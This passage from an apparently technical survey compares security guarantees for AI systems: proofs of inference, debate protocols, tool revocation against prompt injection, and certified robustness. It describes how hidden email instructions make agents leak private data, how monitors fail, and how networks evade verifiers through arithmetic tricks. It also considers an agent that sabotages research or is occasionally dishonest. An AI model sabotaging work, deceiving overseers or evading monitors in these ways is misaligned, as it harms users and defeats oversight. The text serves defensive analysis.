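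Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The server first commits to the value of every unit in the network, using hashes. The client then does the following:

1. Pick a random unit in the last layer, and ask for its value and the values of all the units that feed into it.
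2. Check that the unit's value follows from those inputs and the correct weights.
3. Move to one of those inputs at random and repeat the check, until the path reaches the original query.

Checking isolated units would work less well, because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. In experiments on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues found that the path test always distinguished models that behaved very differently.

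A server that makes up internal values to support an answer of its choice is a stronger attacker than one that only runs a different model. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that such forgery is hard, and all the forgeries they tried failed. They have not proved the conjecture by reduction from a hard problem, so their evidence is the same kind that supported many image defences before Athalye and colleagues broke them.

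Repetition helps the client here. If each check had only a 10 per cent chance of catching a false answer, a server that gave 100 false answers would have about a 0.003 per cent chance of going undetected. The risk of detection is enough to deter a provider who would lose money if caught, but it doesn't protect a customer who would be seriously harmed by a single false answer.

Records of training and inference certify which computation ran, but not that its result is safe. If the declared data contain poisoned examples, the training record is still valid, but the model has a backdoor. If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer from the right model, the server can still prove that the right model gave it. The records are useful because other guarantees depend on them. A certificate or test result for one model is no use to a customer whose provider runs a different one.

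### Debate between AIs

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for a client who can ask two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree, the client has them narrow the disagreement down to a single step of the computation, which the client then checks. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so narrowing down a billion steps by halving takes about 30 rounds.

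Debate extends this idea to questions that require human judgement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue about a question in front of a human judge. In later versions, the debaters break a difficult claim into simpler ones until they reach one the judge can settle directly. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, whereas a judge who simply checks an answer can decide only questions in NP.

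Cryptographers would call this a proof rather than an argument, because a lie fails however much computing power the liar has. But the honest debater needs unlimited computing power too. With less, it can lose to an *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into claims that are too hard to check. Suppose an argument consists of 1,000 claims about how many prime factors various huge numbers have, and one of the claims is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake.

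*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, they would have to document why every part of it works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs so that they don't have to write out the whole argument. A prover breaks the answer into claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give many of the claims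 low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computation.

Under this rule, the protocol can also reject true answers. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 per cent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 37 per cent. An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small differences in the estimator's probabilities. With software, for example, the prover could supply many overlapping tests. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the answer even if it is true, which makes debate less useful without making it less safe.

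The 2025 protocol is more practical than the original proposal, but it survives only a weaker attacker. The honest estimator needs about as much computing power as a dishonest prover, and the proof constructs the estimator's strategy only after the prover's strategy is fixed. The main theorem also initially contained an error caused by the definition of stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected it.

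*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. To rely on debate, the company would have to show that the agent has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest after deployment, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The work must tolerate errors because the guarantee is about average behavior. An agent that is dishonest in one task out of 1,000 will be dishonest about ten times in 10,000 tasks, which is acceptable only if no single task can do great damage.

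### Limits on what an agent may do

A developer can also assume that attackers will fool the model, and design the system to limit the damage. CaMeL, a 2025 system for AI agents, plans from the user's request alone, without showing the planner untrusted text such as emails and web pages. Ordinary code then checks each tool call, including where its data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why a list of permitted tools isn't enough. If an agent may send email, a hidden instruction can make it leak private data in an email that looks normal.

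*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for agents that fix their plan before they read untrusted text. In one example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has her account number in memory and can fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. To prevent the leak, a monitor removes the agent's web access as soon as the agent reads the email.

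Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that a hidden instruction could use. Dongol proves, using a proof assistant to check the proof, that the attacker then learns nothing it wouldn't have learned if the agent's model always ignored untrusted instructions. The attacker can choose which text the model obeys and when, provided that the timing is fixed in advance and each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes prompts or how much computing power it has.

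The guarantee depends heavily on the details of the monitor, as some of Dongol's other examples show:

- If the monitor revokes the tools only after the agent has read the email, a hidden instruction can act in between.
- If Alice approves the sending of one message but not its exact text, a hidden instruction can use her approval to send private data.
- If Alice approves the exact text, an attacker who sees when messages arrive can still learn whether a secret is identical to that text. When the two match, the message goes out one step early.
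- If a hidden instruction can overwrite the agent's stored data, private information can leak through a message that the agent was going to send anyway.

Revoking tools also makes the agent less useful, since Alice's agent can no longer reply to an email after reading it. A monitor that blocks everything would satisfy the definition. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose model decides every step as it goes, or instructions that do damage without leaking anything, such as deleting files.

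*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) similarly says that rules about privileges allow deterministic guarantees but need careful specification. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) considers who should write that specification. People can make mistakes, and if a language model writes it, an attacker may be able to persuade the model to write a bad rule, so the attacker's skill matters again.

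In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) find both problems in existing systems. FIDES enforces its rules with ordinary code, but people have to assign the rules to each tool by hand. Progent offers a mode in which a language model updates the rules, so a malicious web page might cause the model to relax them. Conseca uses a language model to write a new policy for each task, so the defence depends on the same kind of model it is supposed to protect.

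Villa and colleagues also use a game to define security for AI systems, including agents. In one version, a polynomial-time attacker studies the model, then chooses the prompt and the surrounding text. The attacker wins if the answer breaks a requirement $\phi$, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The system is secure if no such attacker wins much more often than the system fails without an attacker. They prove that if one component securely meets one part of the requirement, and a filter securely checks the other part, the combination is secure for both.

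The theorem lets designers divide a large problem into smaller ones, but no one has shown that an existing model or filter meets the definition. Villa and colleagues accept that $\phi$ can't be written as a program. They also expect the filter may have to be about as complex as the model, in line with the impossibility result of Ball, Gluch and colleagues. For now, permissions offer a firmer guarantee because "the agent may not fetch web pages" is a rule that a program can check.

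### Rounding errors

Certificates for image classifiers also depend on the code behaving as the proof assumes. The proofs behind smoothing and exact verification use real numbers, but computers round them to a limited number of digits. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used these rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance from the image to the boundary between the two labels. The attack moves the image straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of nearby points that the computer can represent. If rounding has made the computed radius slightly too large, one of these points may be across the boundary.

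| Certificate | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Exact radius, random linear classifiers | About 50% |
| β-CROWN, very small network | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver, ordinary small network | 15.8% |
| Randomized smoothing, handwritten digits | Up to 21.1% |

These rates should be zero, or at most about 0.1 per cent for smoothing. An attack counts as successful if the computed size of the change is within the radius, and that computation also involves rounding. When Jin and colleagues used a strict upper bound on the size instead, the success rate against the random linear classifiers fell to about 5 per cent.

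Most of these failures would do little harm. The error can be as small as the thirteenth decimal place, and an attacker who can change an image by the certified radius can probably change it by slightly more. But subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't reliable, because the error can reach about 1,000 when the numbers are extreme. Interval arithmetic is sound because it tracks a lower and an upper bound through every operation and always rounds outwards. It stopped all the attacks on the random linear classifiers.

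Rounding is more dangerous when the attacker supplies the network. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a computer can't represent $2^{53}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{53}$, so the order of operations matters:

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad\text{but}\qquad(2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

A network can detect what kind of machine it is running on by computing a sum whose result depends on the machine's arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a classifier of handwritten digits that is 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed this kind of flaw. The verifiers also missed a flaw that depends on the order in which the machine adds numbers, although that flaw did not activate on any of the setups tested.

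A verifier using exact arithmetic would make the same mistake, because the deployed network doesn't use exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest making the deployed computation deterministic and having the verifier follow the same order of operations, precision and rounding. A buyer who hopes certificates will expose a planted flaw therefore has to certify the network as it runs on the buyer's own machines.

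### Bad random numbers and repeated draws

Randomized smoothing needs random noise as well as correct arithmetic. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) considers an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator. The most effective attack changed one bit in each 64-bit number so that the noise was always positive. Among the CIFAR-10 images whose label stayed the same, 28 per cent received a certified radius more than 1.5 times the correct one. In the worst case, the radius was 81 times too large. With default settings, the standard NIST tests for random number generators did not catch the attacks.

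Few attackers can change a defender's random number generator, but Dahiya and colleagues recall that the NSA got a generator with a backdoor into an official standard, and that a widely used security library made that generator its default.

Most machine learning software uses fast random number generators that aren't designed to resist attackers. A defender can use a cryptographic generator with a secret seed instead. If the votes differed noticeably from those under true randomness, the smoothed classifier would be an efficient test that breaks the generator. Smoothing then depends on a hardness assumption, but only that one-way functions exist.

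Even with perfect random numbers, up to one in 1,000 smoothing certificates may be false. An attacker who resubmits an image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, could therefore have up to a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one false certificate.

Most false certificates are only slightly wrong. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$ and the top label's true share of the votes is 90 per cent, so the correct radius is 0.641. With 100,000 votes, the chance of certifying a radius above 0.65 is less than one in 10 billion.

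The defender can also lower the error level, a setting that works much like key length in cryptography and has few equivalents in other defences for AI systems. Reducing it from one in 1,000 to one in a billion lowers the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.53\sigma$. A million resubmissions would then have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a false certificate.

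### The certificates compared

A capable AI gains nothing by searching for adversarial examples that a sound certificate rules out. It would do better to look for a bug in the code, a change the budget doesn't cover, or a tool the monitor failed to revoke. The last column of the table is therefore as important as the one before it.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Strongest attacker it survives | How it fails |
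|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | No first-order method does much better than the one used in training | First-order, by conjecture | A new kind of search |
| Measured resistance to jailbreaks | Real attackers resemble the testers | Attackers like those in the test | A better or shared jailbreak |
| Cap on attempts | The provider can count attempts, and each has a small chance of success | Query-limited | New accounts, or a copy of the weights |
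| Signed inputs | Nobody can forge signatures | Polynomial-time, within the budget | Forgery, a replaced key, or an input the attacker writes and signs |
| Training record | Secure hashes and signatures, and a signing program that resists tampering | Polynomial-time trainer with one attempt | A few bad updates, hidden changes, or a cracked signing program |
| Inference record | Different models leave different internal values | A server that substitutes another model | Forged internal values |
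| Debate, 2018 | The honest debater has unlimited computing power | Unbounded | An honest debater too weak to find the flaw |
| Debate, 2023 | The debaters can write out the full argument | Exponential-time | Arguments too long to write out |
| Debate, 2025 | The honest side has computing power comparable to the liar's | A liar with similar computing power | A much stronger liar, or a true answer with no stable argument |
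| Revoking an agent's tools | The monitor works, and each hidden instruction makes one tool call | Unbounded | A bug, a tool left available, or damage without a leak |
| Self-correction of a suspect model | The true labels follow a suitable rule, and the model is fixed | Unbounded | Labels without that structure, as with photographs |
| Randomized smoothing | Good random numbers and careful rounding | Unbounded, within the budget | A tampered generator, many resubmissions, or a change outside the budget |
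| Exact verification | The deployed network computes exactly what the verifier analysed | Unbounded, within the budget | Different arithmetic, or a change outside the budget |
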